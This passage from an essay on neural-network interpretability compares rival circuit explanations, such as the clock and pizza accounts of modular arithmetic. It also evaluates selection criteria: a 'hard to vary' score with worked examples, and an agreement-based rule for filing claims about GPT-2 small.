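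Two explanations can also both be true because they describe the network at different levels of detail. McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways to carry out a single, more abstract procedure, in which different groups of neurons narrow down the answer in different ways. The procedure resembles a standard method for finding a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each neuron responds to a set of answers that are similar in some way, and the right answer is the one that best fits all the sets.

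So "this network uses a clock" and "this network narrows down the answer" can both be true, but "it uses only a clock" and "it uses only a pizza" can't. To show that a disagreement is only about levels, researchers have to derive one description from the other, or both from a third. Wu and colleagues did this for the patterns in individual neurons, deriving both from their own account. But the two earlier accounts, that these networks multiply matrices and that they compare cosets, also describe how the neurons work together, and those descriptions were incomplete or wrong.

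Méloux and colleagues tried to rule out differences of level by keeping the question and the kind of simplification fixed. The disagreements in Mahale's study are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues' circuit has both earlier and later parts, so an analysis that finds mostly early components and one that finds mostly late ones might each have found part of the same mechanism. However, Mahale also checked which sentences each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60 percent of the sentences, which is hardly more than chance given how often each was right. If the circuits were versions of the same mechanism, they should have succeeded and failed on more of the same sentences.

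### Choosing by virtue

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the conflict over group operations to argue that researchers need general criteria for choosing between explanations. They propose a list of *explanatory virtues*, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The list includes accuracy, success with new data, simplicity, unification of many observations, and appeal to general laws.

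They also want explanations to be *hard to vary*, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is easy to vary if someone can keep rescuing it with small changes whenever the evidence goes against it, as biologists could do with some just-so stories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give each explanation E a score:

hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data, and k(E) measures how complex E is. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers its score.

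For example, suppose we measure complexity in bits and use logarithms to base 2. An explanation that takes 20 bits to write down and gives the data a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores −10 − 20 = −30. Adding an exception takes another 5 bits and makes the data eight times as probable. The score falls to −7 − 25 = −32, so by this measure the explanation is better without the exception.

This definition compares an explanation only with its close variants. Two very different explanations can both be hard to vary, even if one scores −30 and the other −50, so being hard to vary does not show that an explanation is better than its rivals. Comparing the scores would help more, but when two explanations fit the data perfectly, any difference between their scores comes only from their complexity.

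Whether the simpler explanation is more likely to be true depends on how networks work. The formula does not justify assuming that each extra bit of complexity halves an explanation's probability before we see any data. If we do assume this, the score is the logarithm of the explanation's probability given the data, apart from a constant, and a 10-point lead would make one explanation about 1,000 times as probable as another.

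For some networks, there is evidence for a version of the idea that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Networks trained on rearrangements more often learned the representation that needs 25 neurons than the one that needs 100. This is a good reason to expect them to use circuits with fewer neurons, and it comes from knowledge of the subject, as Woodward recommends. But it doesn't follow that explanations researchers can write in fewer words are more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves regard the right measure of simplicity as an open question.

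Preferring simpler explanations also does not always settle which one to accept. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that anyone should dismiss an explanation just because it involves one more neuron than its rival. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a case in which the two simplest explanations are mirror images of each other, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either.

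Accuracy and success with new data are evidence that an explanation is true, because a false one is less likely to have them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate the proofs that Wu and colleagues used as the most promising of the four methods they compare, partly because these proofs favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. However, nobody has yet found a way to get informative guarantees from such proofs for much larger models.

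### Choosing by agreement

Mahale's remedy does not require anyone to decide which analysis is best. The analyst lists all the defensible ways of doing the analysis, with a source for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into claims. A company may then file a claim only if a large enough share of the analyses produce it:

share of analyses that agree ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the amount of disagreement the regulator will tolerate. Even with α at 20 percent, a claim needs 80 percent agreement to pass. The most common claim about GPT-2 small had 41.1 percent. A much vaguer claim, which distinguished only two possibilities, had 72.9 percent and also failed.

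This rule is useful for deciding when a company is entitled to make a claim. An analyst who tries twenty settings and reports the most impressive result would have to reveal that the others disagreed. But agreement is evidence of truth only if the analyses would be less likely to agree on a false claim than on a true one.

Suppose a behavior comes mainly from the early, middle or late layers, and we have no initial reason to prefer any of them. Each analysis has a 60 percent chance of picking the right group of layers and a 20 percent chance of picking each of the two wrong groups. If three analyses make their errors independently and all pick the late layers, the probability that they are right is 0.216 ÷ (0.216 + 0.008 + 0.008), or about 93 percent. If they always make the same errors, the second and third analyses add no evidence, and the probability is still 60 percent. Mahale's analyses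 all used the same software library and related search methods, so their errors are probably far from independent.

Mahale's random circuits with 1,000 or more connections agreed perfectly, because each touched every component and the program could produce only one claim about them. They would have passed the filing rule at any tolerance, although they contained no information about how the model finds "Mary". So the rule also needs a baseline: a claim should count only if the analyses agree on it more than they would for random circuits or an untrained network.

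The rule can also reject true claims. If only one of the listed methods can detect the real mechanism, the correct claim will be in the minority. If a network has two mechanisms and half the analyses find each one, neither claim will reach 80 percent. The company could claim that the network has both, but it would need experiments to support this.
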